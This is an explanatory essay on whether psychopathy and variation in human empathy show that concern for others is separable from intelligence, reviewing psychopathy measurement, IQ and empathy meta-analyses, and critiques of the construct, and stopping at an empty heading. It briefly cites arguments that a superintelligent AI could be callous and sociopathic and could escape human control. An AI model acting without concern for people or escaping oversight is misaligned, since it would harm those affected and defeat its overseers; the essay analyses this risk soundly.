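# Psychopathy and human variation in empathy as evidence that kindness is separable from intelligence

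## What is the argument, and what would it mean for kindness to be separable?

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsiveness. People have these traits in different degrees, and some who have them strongly can still reason, plan and talk well. That combination has puzzled psychiatrists since at least the 1940s, and it now also interests people who want to know whether a very capable machine would care about anyone. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent AI system will be more moral. An intelligent person who doesn't care what happens to others looks like a counterexample to the idea that intelligence brings morality with it.

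Kindness here means concern for the welfare of others for its own sake, strong enough to affect what one does. With that definition in place, the argument runs:

1. Some people are highly capable and have little or no concern for others.
2. So capability does not guarantee concern.
3. So concern, where it exists, has causes of its own.
4. So a process that builds capability may fail to build concern.

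Premise 1 is a factual claim, and the rest of the argument depends on it. The step to 2 is safe, because one real exception, however rare, is enough to disprove a guarantee. The step to 3 is weaker. If capability is not enough for concern, something else makes the difference, but it could be either an ingredient that callous people lack or a fault that they have. These two possibilities have very different consequences for anyone building a mind from scratch. The word "may" matters a great deal in 4, because a process that builds capability might also supply the other causes of concern, as growing up in a human family usually does.

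Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the argument most directly in *Response to nostalgebraist*, where he calls high-functioning sociopaths "something close to an existence proof" of highly competent agents without innate feelings of friendship or compassion. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he adds that evolution gave humans social instincts and that AI developers do not yet know how to do the equivalent. In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) treat psychopathy and two related traits, narcissism and Machiavellianism, as a human model for AI systems that behave badly.

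Byrnes's evidence for premise 1 is thin. His examples are Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, and an unnamed acquaintance who rose to head research at a major university, but he reports no clinical assessment of either man. He also concedes that sociopaths have typical weaknesses, such as an unusual aversion to tedious work that would serve their own long-term plans. Byrnes thinks this aversion isn't deeply connected to their lack of compassion and that one underlying brain difference causes both, though he says he cannot prove this. If he were wrong, and poor planning always came with callousness, there would be no clean example of premise 1.

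### The general claim behind it

The argument is meant to support the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who gave the thesis its name and standard wording, writes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complex goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, narrows the thesis further, claiming that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, so long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

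Both versions are about which minds are possible. Step 4 of the argument is about which minds a given training method is likely to produce, and neither version implies anything about that. Someone could fully accept orthogonality and still expect ordinary training to produce kind machines.

Callous humans give the case for orthogonality a real example, where philosophers otherwise have thought experiments. But the example involves a familiar goal, self-interest, which is a long way from "almost any goal". Armstrong offers a wider range of examples. He lists scientists from the humanitarian (Darwin) to the monstrous (Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons unit) and suggests that high intelligence did little to shape their ethics. The list is only weak evidence, since the names weren't chosen at random, though Armstrong claims little more for it. Bostrom warns against reading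 much into human differences at all. He imagines the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side and remarks that they would look nearly identical, because all human minds form a small, tight cluster among possible minds. If concern for others varies so much within that cluster, it could presumably vary more outside it. But the way traits go together within the cluster may not hold outside it either.

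The argument also depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom defines it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out any wisdom about which ends are worth having. A philosopher who thinks a fully rational being would see the force of morality can therefore still accept the orthogonality thesis, by denying that intelligence in this sense amounts to full rationality. Müller, a philosopher of AI, objects that the usual case for existential risk needs a general notion of intelligence for the claim that AI could escape human control, and this narrower, instrumental one for orthogonality. It is easy to confuse different senses of intelligence in people too. A man who does well on an IQ test but cannot keep to a plan for six months is intelligent in one sense but not in Bostrom's. Premise 1 therefore supports orthogonality only if the callous person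 is good at getting things done.

### Three things "separable" can mean

People who call kindness separable from intelligence may mean that the two are weakly correlated across people, so you could predict little about how kind someone is from how clever they are. They may instead mean a dissociation within a person, where one ability has failed while the other works normally. Or they may mean that kindness and intelligence have at least partly different causes or mechanisms. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

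To illustrate, suppose each house on a street has one boiler that heats both its taps and its radiators. If all the boilers work well and residents set the two temperatures independently, the heat of the taps correlates only weakly with the heat of the radiators, even though both depend on the same boiler and no house has hot taps and radiators that don't work. If the boilers instead age at different rates, houses with good boilers are hot throughout and houses with bad ones are tepid throughout, so the correlation is strong. Yet one of these houses might have a jammed valve that leaves the taps scalding and the radiators cold, which is a dissociation. Finally, suppose every house has a separate electric heater for its taps, and the landlord always services both machines or neither. The taps and radiators now have different heat sources, but they always fail together, so no dissociation appears.

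Psychopathy might be like the jammed valve, which shows that radiators depend on some part that taps can do without, but not that radiators have their own heat source. If concern for others comes mostly from the same learning that makes a person intelligent, and callous people have a specific fault somewhere downstream, then a new mind built by similar learning would probably turn out kind, barring a fault. If concern instead has its own source, such as an inborn drive, then a mind built without that source would have no concern even if nothing went wrong. The existence of capable people without concern is equally consistent with both explanations. So a dissociation is enough to establish step 2, but step 4 is strong only if concern has distinct causes that the training does not supply.

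Someone who thinks kindness and intelligence share a source can predict that careful testing of callous people will also find faults in their judgment. If learning what matters to other people and learning how the world works depend on each other, a person who lacks one should be impaired in the other.

A dissociation in one direction, where people reason well but lack concern for others, could also occur without damage to anything specific to kindness. Kindness may demand more of the brain than reasoning does, and so fail first when the brain is under strain. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, which has cases in both directions. Here the second direction would be people who reason poorly but whose concern for others is intact.

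The weak correlation between intelligence and kindness matters least to the argument as stated, because a single intelligent but unkind person is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, whatever the overall trend. It matters more to a hopeful reply people sometimes make, that greater intelligence tends to bring greater kindness even if it doesn't ensure it.

### Kindness and the kinds of empathy

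Most of the research bearing on premise 1 is about empathy, a word psychologists use for several things. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily sharing it or caring about it. Affective (or emotional) empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feeling, such as distress at their distress. Empathic concern is warm, other-directed feeling for someone in need.

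Suppose a man on a railway platform takes a phone call and begins to weep. One bystander has good cognitive empathy. He sees at once that the man has had news of a death and has stopped watching his bag, so he steals it. A woman nearby has plenty of affective empathy, but it doesn't help the man, because she finds his weeping so upsetting that she walks to the far end of the platform to get away from it. A student feels a rush of sympathy and hopes somebody will help, then boards his train. He has empathic concern, but not enough to count as kindness under the definition above. An off-duty nurse, who has seen a great deal of grief and feels fairly calm, sits down beside the man and misses her own train because she wants him to be all right. Of the four, she is the kind one, though she may have felt less than the woman who walked away.

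Of the three, empathic concern is closest to kindness. *Not Just for Therapy Chatbots*, an essay on compassion in AI, cites work in which highly impersonal acts of altruism, such as donating a kidney, were associated with more empathic concern and less coldheartedness. It also cites a finding that perspective-taking, a form of cognitive empathy, is associated with moral regard for a wider range of others, so understanding others may contribute something to kindness. Its main example is psychopathy, which it presents as skill at reading other people's minds without the feeling that would motivate care. Researchers dispute how complete that lack of feeling is.

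Kindness also differs from cooperation. Byrnes gives the example of companies, which do not care about one another's profits but cooperate all the time through contracts, escrow, audited accounts and reputation. A callous person can keep promises for the same reasons a company does. Good behavior is therefore weak evidence of kindness when it serves the person's own interests. A low score on an empathy test is only indirect evidence that someone lacks kindness, since the nurse might get one too.

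### How psychologists measure psychopathy

The modern description of psychopathy begins with the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley and his book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), about patients committed for hospital treatment. According to the online psychology textbook Noba, Cleckley saw a deep emotional disorder behind an outward appearance of good mental health. He drew up 16 criteria from his cases, including signs of apparent stability such as charm, intelligence and an absence of nervousness. If intelligence helps a patient qualify as a psychopath, then the finding that Cleckley's psychopaths were intelligent is partly a result of the definition. His cases are still evidence that psychopathy and intelligence can occur together, but not of how often they do.

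Cleckley's list was the starting point for the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which remains the standard assessment in prisons and forensic hospitals. An assessor interviews the person, reads the institutional files and rates 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (clearly present), for a total between 0 and 40. The usual threshold for calling someone a psychopath is 30, although *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, a review of the research on empathy, notes that European countries use 25. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of moral decisions, describes how 18 of the items fall into four facets, which make up two broad factors.

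| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | Interpersonal | superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation |
| Factor 1 | Affective | lack of remorse or guilt, shallow affect, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility |
| Factor 2 | Lifestyle | proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, parasitic lifestyle, lack of realistic long-term goals |
| Factor 2 | Antisocial | poor behavioral control, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, revocation of conditional release, criminal versatility |

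The other two items, on promiscuity and on short marriages, count toward the total and belong to no facet.

The total PCL-R score tracks kindness only loosely. The affective facet, which bears on concern for others, contributes at most 8 of the 40 points. A person with zero on all four of its items could in principle score 32 and pass the threshold, though in practice the traits tend to go together. Someone with full marks on every item of Factor 1 and an orderly, law-abiding life would score 16, far below the threshold. Yet premise 1 is about people like this, who are charming, remorseless and self-controlled. Cleckley's criteria tilted the category toward intelligence, but the PCL-R tilts it toward people who plan badly, because it gives points for impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals. Studies that report only total scores are therefore poor tests of the argument. Results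 for Factor 1 are better evidence, and results for the affective facet are better still.

Psychologists also disagree about what counts as psychopathy. *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions*, a study of violent offenders, describes a rival three-factor model that drops almost all the items about crime, on the view that criminality is a result of psychopathy rather than part of it. The PCL-R is also slow to administer, and its questions about revoked parole are of little use with people who have never been in prison. Researchers studying the general public therefore use self-report questionnaires, including the Self-Report Psychopathy scale, the Levenson scale, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory and the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure. The last two also measure boldness or fearlessness, which does not in itself indicate unkindness. All of these questionnaires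 depend on honest answers from people who may be habitual liars.

None of these instruments sharply separates psychopaths from everyone else. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* (2023), a study of a treatment program for sexual offenders, notes that research supports treating psychopathy as a matter of degree, with cut-offs between 25 and 30 depending partly on whether the assessor had an interview or only the files. The "psychopaths" in a study are people who scored above a chosen cut-off. Premise 1 should be read as a claim about people with very little concern for others, since the scales do not identify a group with none.

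Psychopathy is also distinct from antisocial personality disorder, the diagnosis in the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, for people who are aggressive and impulsive and who violate the rights of others. The manual has no separate diagnosis of psychopathy, and it doesn't list "sociopath", Byrnes's word, as a diagnosis. Viding and McCrory (2018), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, report that only a minority of people with the antisocial diagnosis meet the PCL-R criteria. They write that psychopathic offenders differ from other offenders in their relative absence of guilt, little concern for others' suffering, and shallow bonds.

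Researchers who study children use the term "callous-unemotional traits" for low guilt, low empathy and low concern for others. Viding and McCrory refuse to call any child a psychopath, partly because these features are not fixed in childhood and many outcomes remain open. The DSM-5 covers the traits with a specifier, "with limited prosocial emotions", that a clinician can add to a diagnosis of conduct disorder. The child must have shown at least two of four features over at least a year and in more than one setting: lack of remorse or guilt, callous lack of empathy, lack of concern about performance at school or elsewhere, and shallow emotion. Because the specifier applies only to conduct disorder, it doesn't cover callous children who behave well. Viding and McCrory say such children exist, but that high levels of the traits are rare without clinical levels of disruptive behavior.

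## Are callous people more or less intelligent than others?

On average, callous people are slightly less intelligent than others, but the difference is so small that a person's psychopathy score would barely help you guess their IQ. The most detailed figures come from *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pools 143 correlations from 94 earlier studies, covering 46,784 people. Some of those studies looked at antisocial personality disorder or at conduct problems in children rather than psychopathy. The psychopathy result in an earlier version of the analysis (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) came from 27,094 people.

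The correlation (r) between total psychopathy and IQ is −.07, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relation. Differences in psychopathy statistically account for about half of one percent of the differences in IQ. Results vary more across the individual parts of psychopathy.

| Part of psychopathy | Correlation with IQ | Number of correlations pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | −.07 | 105 |
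| Factor 1 (interpersonal and affective) | .01 | 73 |
| Factor 2 (lifestyle and antisocial) | −.09 | 59 |
| Interpersonal facet | .14 | 11 |
| Affective facet | −.16 | 12 |
| Lifestyle facet | −.05 | 11 |
| Antisocial facet | −.12 | 6 |

The affective facet is the closest measure in the table to a lack of kindness, and its correlation with intelligence is the strongest of the seven. The 95% confidence interval runs from −.27 to −.05, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, and it appears on both verbal (−.18) and nonverbal (−.12) tests. If kindness and intelligence were cleanly separate, it should be near zero. It is small but negative, as you would expect if concern for others and intelligence came partly from the same source.

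There are other possible explanations. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that people with psychopathic traits may miss school through truancy, suspension or prison, and so gain less IQ from education. They also suggest that some genes might affect both psychopathy and intelligence. The interview could also contribute, because assessors judge remorse partly from what a person tells them, and a clever person who feels none has a better idea of what to say. Some intelligent, callous people would then get low scores for callousness, which would make it look more closely linked to low intelligence than it is.

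Factor 1's correlation with IQ can average near zero because its two facets correlate with IQ in opposite directions. If the facets are weighted equally and have the same spread, their sum correlates with IQ at (.14 − .16)/√(2 + 2c), where c is the correlation between the facets. This is about −.01 for any c from 0 to 1, close to the .01 in the table. A study that reports only Factor 1 could therefore find no relation with intelligence even though both facets have one.

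The positive correlation, for the interpersonal facet, is the less certain of the two. Its confidence interval starts at .00, and it disappears on verbal tests (−.03), which is odd if charm and manipulation depend on verbal skill. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2021) found no relation between this facet and intelligence.

Michels's meta-analysis covers 143 studies of the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Narcissism and Machiavellianism had no significant relation to intelligence. Psychopathy had a correlation of −.075 with intelligence across 34,253 people, and the negative relation appeared in Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial half of psychopathy. Michels considers these relations too weak to matter in practice.

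*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two rival hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people exploit others more because they can get away with it. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate others because they can't succeed in more accepted ways. Across 48 samples and 10,313 people, the average correlations between intelligence and the Dark Triad traits fell between −.05 and .03, which supported neither hypothesis. Too few of the studies reported facets of these traits separately for the analysis to detect opposite effects canceling out.

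### What the correlations mean for one person

Test makers scale IQ to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. Someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, roughly the top 2%, therefore has a predicted IQ of 100 + 15 × 2 × r, where r is the correlation between psychopathy and IQ. The total-score correlation of −.07 gives a predicted IQ of about 98. For someone equally far above average on the affective facet, where r is −.16, the prediction is about 95.

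Individual IQs vary around these predictions almost as much as they do in the whole population, with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − r²), or just under 15 in both cases. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of an IQ above 115, which is higher than five-sixths of the population, is about 13% in the first case and 9% in the second. A city of a million adults would have about 23,000 people at least this callous, and well over a thousand of them would have IQs above 115.

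This is good evidence that some people are highly capable and have little concern for others, though a high IQ doesn't guarantee that someone can carry out a long plan.

### Prisoners and the brilliant psychopath

Just over half of the 105 psychopathy correlations come from prisons, youth detention, secure hospitals and probation services. These samples can distort the result in either direction. If clever, callous people tend to avoid arrest, they will be underrepresented in prison, and callousness will look more closely tied to low intelligence than it is. But low intelligence and callousness may each make prison more likely. Intelligent prisoners would then be more likely than less intelligent ones to be there because they are callous, which would shift the correlation in the opposite direction.

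The setting seems to make little difference to the average correlation. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found r = −.08 in institutions and −.06 in the community, and the gap was not statistically significant. Sex made more difference, with a correlation of −.19 in samples of women and only −.03 in samples of men. The researchers present their explanations for this as speculation.

Restricted range can also weaken the correlation. If everyone in a sample has a fairly high psychopathy score, the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. For example, if prisoners varied only half as much in callousness as people in general, a correlation of −.16 in the general population would shrink to about −.08 among prisoners.

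Michels also pooled the raw scores from seven studies, covering 966 people with an average IQ of 93 and an average score of 25 on the PCL-R's 40-point scale. The correlation between psychopathy and IQ was around −.1 in most of the separate datasets but −.32 in the pooled data. Restricted range within each study could explain the difference. Pooling could also create a correlation if one institution's inmates were both more psychopathic and less educated than another's, even if the two traits were unrelated inside each institution. Michels gives more weight to the full meta-analysis, and he notes that another study corrected for restricted range without much change in its results. That seems right, though the true correlation could well be stronger than −.07. If it were −.32, someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would have only about a 4% chance of an IQ above 115.

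The pooled scores also showed no sign that intelligence rises again among the most psychopathic people. A curved line fitted the scores barely better than a straight one. This is evidence against the popular image of the genius psychopath, which Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues illustrate with Hannibal Lecter, the killer in *The Silence of the Lambs*.

The image of the clever psychopath goes back to clinical writing. Cleckley thought the psychopath "usually more clever than the average person". *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* contrasts this with the later view of Craig Neumann and Robert Hare, who devised the PCL-R. They saw little reason to believe that psychopathic people are of superior intelligence. Cleckley may have been responding to his patients' charm, and Michels thinks he mostly meant a show of intellect rather than high ability. Fame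 probably helps to keep the idea alive, because a callous man who runs a company or evades the police for years is more likely to end up in a book than one who is caught robbing a gas station at nineteen. Byrnes's two examples, a famous fraudster and a head of research, were also noticeable because of their success. But the argument about AI doesn't depend on callous geniuses, since an accountant with an IQ of 118 and no interest in anyone's welfare would also show that intelligence can exist without kindness.

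### Crime and cooperation

People with higher IQs commit less crime on average, and Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which higher intelligence protected against offending. Intelligent people may care more about victims, but they may also have better-paid alternatives to crime, foresee the consequences more clearly or escape conviction more often. If intelligence reduced crime by making people care, it should also reduce offending among people high in psychopathy, but the findings on that group conflict. Muñoz and colleagues (2008) linked higher intelligence to more violent offending in the group, while Salekin and colleagues (2010) found no relation.

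Experiments on cooperation allow a closer look at motives. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave students a nonverbal reasoning test and split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them why. Pairs within each group then played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly for money. In each round, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing with the same partner.

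Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group and stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring one. Someone who hopes that intelligence makes people kinder might reasonably cite this large effect.

The higher-scoring players' cooperation seems to reflect better calculation more than greater concern for their partners. Asked afterward whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers. But the lower-scoring players more often defected just after a round in which both players had cooperated. Doing so gains 2 points immediately but puts the partner's future cooperation at risk. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, cooperating throughout earns 192 points on average, compared with 125 for defecting from the start. The higher-scoring players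 seem to have been better at taking later rounds into account. They were no more forgiving, and if anything they punished defection more reliably.

When the chance of another round fell to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session, so the brighter players were not cooperating out of general goodwill toward their partners. But this isn't clean evidence of pure calculation, because cooperating with a reliable partner still earns more at 50% (96 points against 75). Players just have much less to lose by being suspicious than when another round is likelier.

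Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, raised cooperation, but only temporarily. In a later study, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. The more intelligent players then put less trust in less intelligent partners. They also tried to force their preferred outcome in a game where the players preferred different outcomes but both did better by coordinating, and where the difference at stake was small.

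One result suggests that more intelligent people don't cooperate only for strategic gain. Proto and colleagues describe an experiment by Burks and colleagues (2009) in which one player could send money to another, who could then send some back, with no further rounds. More intelligent players sent more. In the second role, they returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones. They had nothing to gain by returning money, so they presumably cared about fairness, or at least about repaying a favor. That is closer to kindness than strategic cooperation is, though kindness for its own sake would not depend so heavily on what the other person had done first.

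### Intelligence and empathy

Cognitive empathy correlates with IQ, as you might expect of a skill that involves inference. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. *The relationship between subconstructs of empathy and general cognitive ability*, a study of empathy in policing, cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of .24 between test scores and intelligence, although an early study had found only .09. Neither correlation is much evidence about kindness, because kindness requires more than cognitive empathy.

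*Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) combined results from a very large number of studies. According to Freethink's *An enormous study links intelligence and personality in surprising ways*, agreeableness had the weakest correlation with intelligence of the broad traits examined. Yet compassion, one part of agreeableness, was a moderately strong predictor of general mental ability, while politeness, another part, went with lower scores on some abilities. As with Factor 1, the broad trait looks unrelated to intelligence because its components relate to intelligence differently.

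Correlations described as strong in this field can be small. Freethink calls depression a particularly strong predictor of lower intelligence, but Stanek and Ones put that correlation at −.14 before statistical correction and −.18 after it. Some of their results also weakened when they left out Project Talent, the largest study in their collection. Even so, the compassion result agrees with the one for the affective facet, although the two come from different kinds of research. *Empathy and its associations with age and sociodemographic characteristics*, a study of a large British sample, found that people with more education reported both more empathic concern and more perspective-taking. But education is only a rough stand-in for intelligence, and people who have spent longer in school may just be better at recognizing the admirable answer on a questionnaire.

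Few studies have examined how IQ relates to affective empathy, as distinct from concern. The best guess is that concern has a weak positive relation with intelligence, whereas the two would be unrelated if they were completely separate.

### Minds outside the human range

A weak positive relation between intelligence and kindness slightly supports the hope that greater intelligence tends to bring greater kindness. If the correlation between intelligence and callousness is r = −.16, people with an IQ of 145 would on average be about half a standard deviation less callous than the general population, but nearly a third of them would still be more callous than the average person. Selecting people for intelligence would therefore be a very inefficient way to find kind people.

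If the same line extended to a mind ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence, that mind would be 1.6 standard deviations less callous than average. There is no reason to trust that number, because nobody in these studies was anywhere near that intelligent. IQ also ranks people against one another, so it isn't clear what ten standard deviations would mean for a machine.

A correlation also reveals only the effects of things that vary, and more data from humans would not fix this. If every garden in a village gets the same rain, rainfall will not correlate with the harvest, however much the crops need it. Almost everyone in these samples had inherited human social instincts and had grown up depending on other people. The correlation with intelligence would be weak whether concern for others came from those instincts or from learning that nearly every human is intelligent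 enough to do. We therefore can't use it to infer whether a capable machine without those instincts would care about anyone.

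## Do people with psychopathy really lack empathy?

On average, people with psychopathy report less empathy than other people, but the difference is modest, and researchers who test prisoners often don't find it. Premise 1 of the argument is that some highly capable people have little or no concern for others. Psychopathy supports that premise only if people with high psychopathy scores really do care less.

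### The standard picture

Psychologists have long described people with psychopathy as having low affective empathy but mostly intact cognitive empathy. On this view, they know when another person is afraid or grieving but feel little in response, which would explain how someone can be both cold and a skilled manipulator.

The largest body of evidence for it comes from *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 477 records covering 142,692 people. The 2,065 people high in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy than the 2,438 people low in it. The pattern reversed when the meta-analysis compared antisocial groups, such as offenders, with people who had no such history, leaving out highly psychopathic offenders where the original studies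 allowed that. The antisocial groups scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive empathy and only 0.11 lower on affective empathy, after a correction for missing unpublished studies.

If criminals did badly on every test, or if one kind of empathy were harder to measure, both comparisons should go in the same direction, so the reversal is evidence against both explanations. Campos and colleagues suggest that antisocial people often have weak executive functions, the mental skills that let someone set aside their own point of view and take up another's. But the reversal disappeared when the researchers correlated antisocial behavior with empathy across mostly ordinary members of the public. The correlations were −.11 for cognitive empathy and −.12 for affective empathy. They conclude that the cognitive deficit appears only at the antisocial extreme.

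Their results for the separate parts of psychopathy also fit the standard picture. The affective facet correlated at −.34 with affective empathy and −.27 with cognitive empathy. The lifestyle and antisocial facets had weaker correlations with both kinds of empathy, between −.10 and −.14. Boldness, which some questionnaires count as part of psychopathy, had almost no correlation with cognitive empathy (.03), so the popular image of the charming manipulator may reflect boldness more than callousness.

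A difference of 0.40 standard deviations is small when you compare individuals. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve and you pick one person at random from each, the person from the high-psychopathy group will have more affective empathy about 39% of the time.

Affective empathy is also an imperfect measure of kindness. Campos and colleagues count both sympathy for others and distress at their distress, but only sympathy is close to kindness. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, separate the two by pooling studies that used the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire with a scale for each. Psychopathy correlated at −.29 with empathic concern (sympathy), −.14 with personal distress and −.22 with perspective-taking. So psychopathic people do report less sympathy, but they also report taking other people's perspectives less, by nearly as much,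 and the results therefore don't show a clean split between feeling and understanding.

Those figures come from self-reports. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) covers only tests with right and wrong answers, in which people work out what someone else believes, intends or feels. Across 42 studies and 7,463 people, those with more psychopathic traits did worse. The impairment was greater for the interpersonal and affective traits than for the impulsive and antisocial ones, so general disorganization doesn't easily explain it.

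Psychopathic people probably have a real but small deficit in understanding others, which appears in some sets of studies and not in others. The evidence is mixed on whether they understand thoughts better than feelings. Burghart and Mier describe an experiment by Dolan and Fullam (2004) in which offenders recognized and understood social blunders as well as a comparison group did, but had a poorer grasp of the feelings that followed. In the wider literature, Song and colleagues found a similar impairment on tests about thoughts and tests about feelings. When Campos and colleagues compared high- and low-psychopathy groups, the deficit in cognitive empathy was significant on questionnaires but not on performance tests.

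That small deficit is slight evidence that kindness and intelligence share a source, because if they do, callous people should also have faults in their judgment. But callousness could also cause the deficit. A man with no interest in how his colleagues feel will spend less time working it out, and after thirty years he may be worse at it.

### The challenge

Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025), in *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?*, argue that the standard view that people with psychopathy lack empathy is largely wrong about those who receive the diagnosis. They reviewed 66 studies published between 1980 and 2023, covering 5,711 people assessed with the PCL-R or a related checklist. Of the 1,672 results on empathy in these studies, only 182, or 11%, were statistically significant. The other 89% were null, meaning that any difference was small enough to be due to chance.

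Studies with high statistical power, which have a good chance of detecting a real effect, had a larger share of null results (89.3%) than studies with low power (81.5%). If psychopathic people had a clear empathy deficit, the high-powered studies should have found it more often. They found it less often, as you would expect if small studies get published mainly when they happen to find an effect.

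Most of the participants were in the criminal justice system, and "callous/lack of empathy" is an item on the checklist, so a trained rater had judged many of them to lack empathy. The tests mostly did not confirm this. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, a digest that includes long extracts from the review, gives the reviewers' explanation that clinicians cannot accurately tell who lacks empathy and find traits like remorse hard to score reliably. This matters in court, where a high score can justify a longer sentence on the assumption that the defendant feels nothing for his victims.

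Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who led the review and teaches philosophy and forensic science in Toronto, goes much further in his own writing. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he writes that people with the diagnosis are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders and do not "reliably lack empathy or impulse control". In a 2026 essay for the magazine Aeon, he calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", one that survives although the evidence for it has failed. The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* quotes him as saying that research has refuted or failed to support "virtually every single claim about psychopathy". He also co-wrote *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), which reports mostly null results from brain imaging.

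The review of empathy is stronger than the slogan, but its weakest point is that it counts results instead of averaging them. A count ignores the size of each result, so an effect that just misses statistical significance is recorded as a null, the same as an effect of zero. The reviewers had good reason to count, because more than a third of the studies left out statistics needed for an average, and they estimated that about half of all the results would have been missing or guessed. Campos and colleagues did compute averages, but they had to drop 117 of 541 eligible records because the figures were missing and the original researchers did not supply them. Researchers tend to leave out the numbers for null results, so the averages in that meta-analysis are probably somewhat too large.

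### What an 11% success rate rules out

How strongly the 11% figure counts against a real deficit depends on how often these studies would have detected one. The 66 studies included 5,711 people, an average of about 87 per study. The table shows how often a study of that size would get a significant result at the usual 5% threshold, and how many of the 1,672 results you would then expect to be significant.

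| True correlation between psychopathy and low empathy | Chance of a significant result | Expected number out of 1,672 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 84 |
| .1 | 15% | about 250 |
| .2 | 46% | about 770 |
| .3 | 81% | about 1,350 |
| (actual result) | 11% | 182 |

These calculations are rough because the studies varied in size and contributed about 25 results each, many of them from the same people. A study of 87 people would miss a true correlation of .1 about 85% of the time. The many null results are therefore compatible with a small deficit, but not with a correlation of .2 on every test, which would have produced about four times as many significant results as the reviewers found.

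This does not fit the standard picture well. Campos and colleagues report group differences of 0.40 for affective empathy and 0.22 for cognitive empathy, equivalent to correlations of about .2 and .1. Even if all 1,672 results had concerned cognitive empathy, which has the smaller of the two correlations, more of them should have been significant. If the true correlation were the same everywhere, a value of about .08 would best fit the number of significant results.

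But there is no reason to expect the correlation to be the same on every test. Many of the tests in the review ask people to name the emotion in a face or a voice. That requires understanding, where the standard picture predicts little or no deficit. If one result in seven came from a test with a true correlation of .2 with psychopathy, and the rest came from tests unrelated to it, the success rate would again be about 11%. The overall count therefore cannot distinguish a general absence of deficits from a deficit confined to feeling. It also cannot show that any deficit exists. There were 182 significant results, more than the 84 expected from chance alone, but Larsen and colleagues think flexible analysis produced many of them.

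The comparison between high- and low-powered studies is also less decisive than it looks, because most of the 66 studies could have had high power only for deficits larger than the ones in dispute. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .1, a study needs about 783 people, and for .2 it needs about 194. The studies had 5,711 participants in total, so at most seven could have had 783 people and at most 29 could have had 194.

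Two features of research in prisons could also hide a real deficit. First, the comparison group usually consists of other offenders. If Campos and colleagues are right that offenders have poor cognitive empathy, psychopathic prisoners may look normal beside them and still have less empathy than the general public. Second, a high total on the checklist is only a loose guide to callousness. Campos and colleagues give the example of a repeat offender with a long history of drug abuse, who can qualify as a psychopath mostly through Factor 2. If many people in the "psychopathic" groups are like him, we shouldn't expect those groups to show much lack of concern.

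### Can the tests measure empathy?

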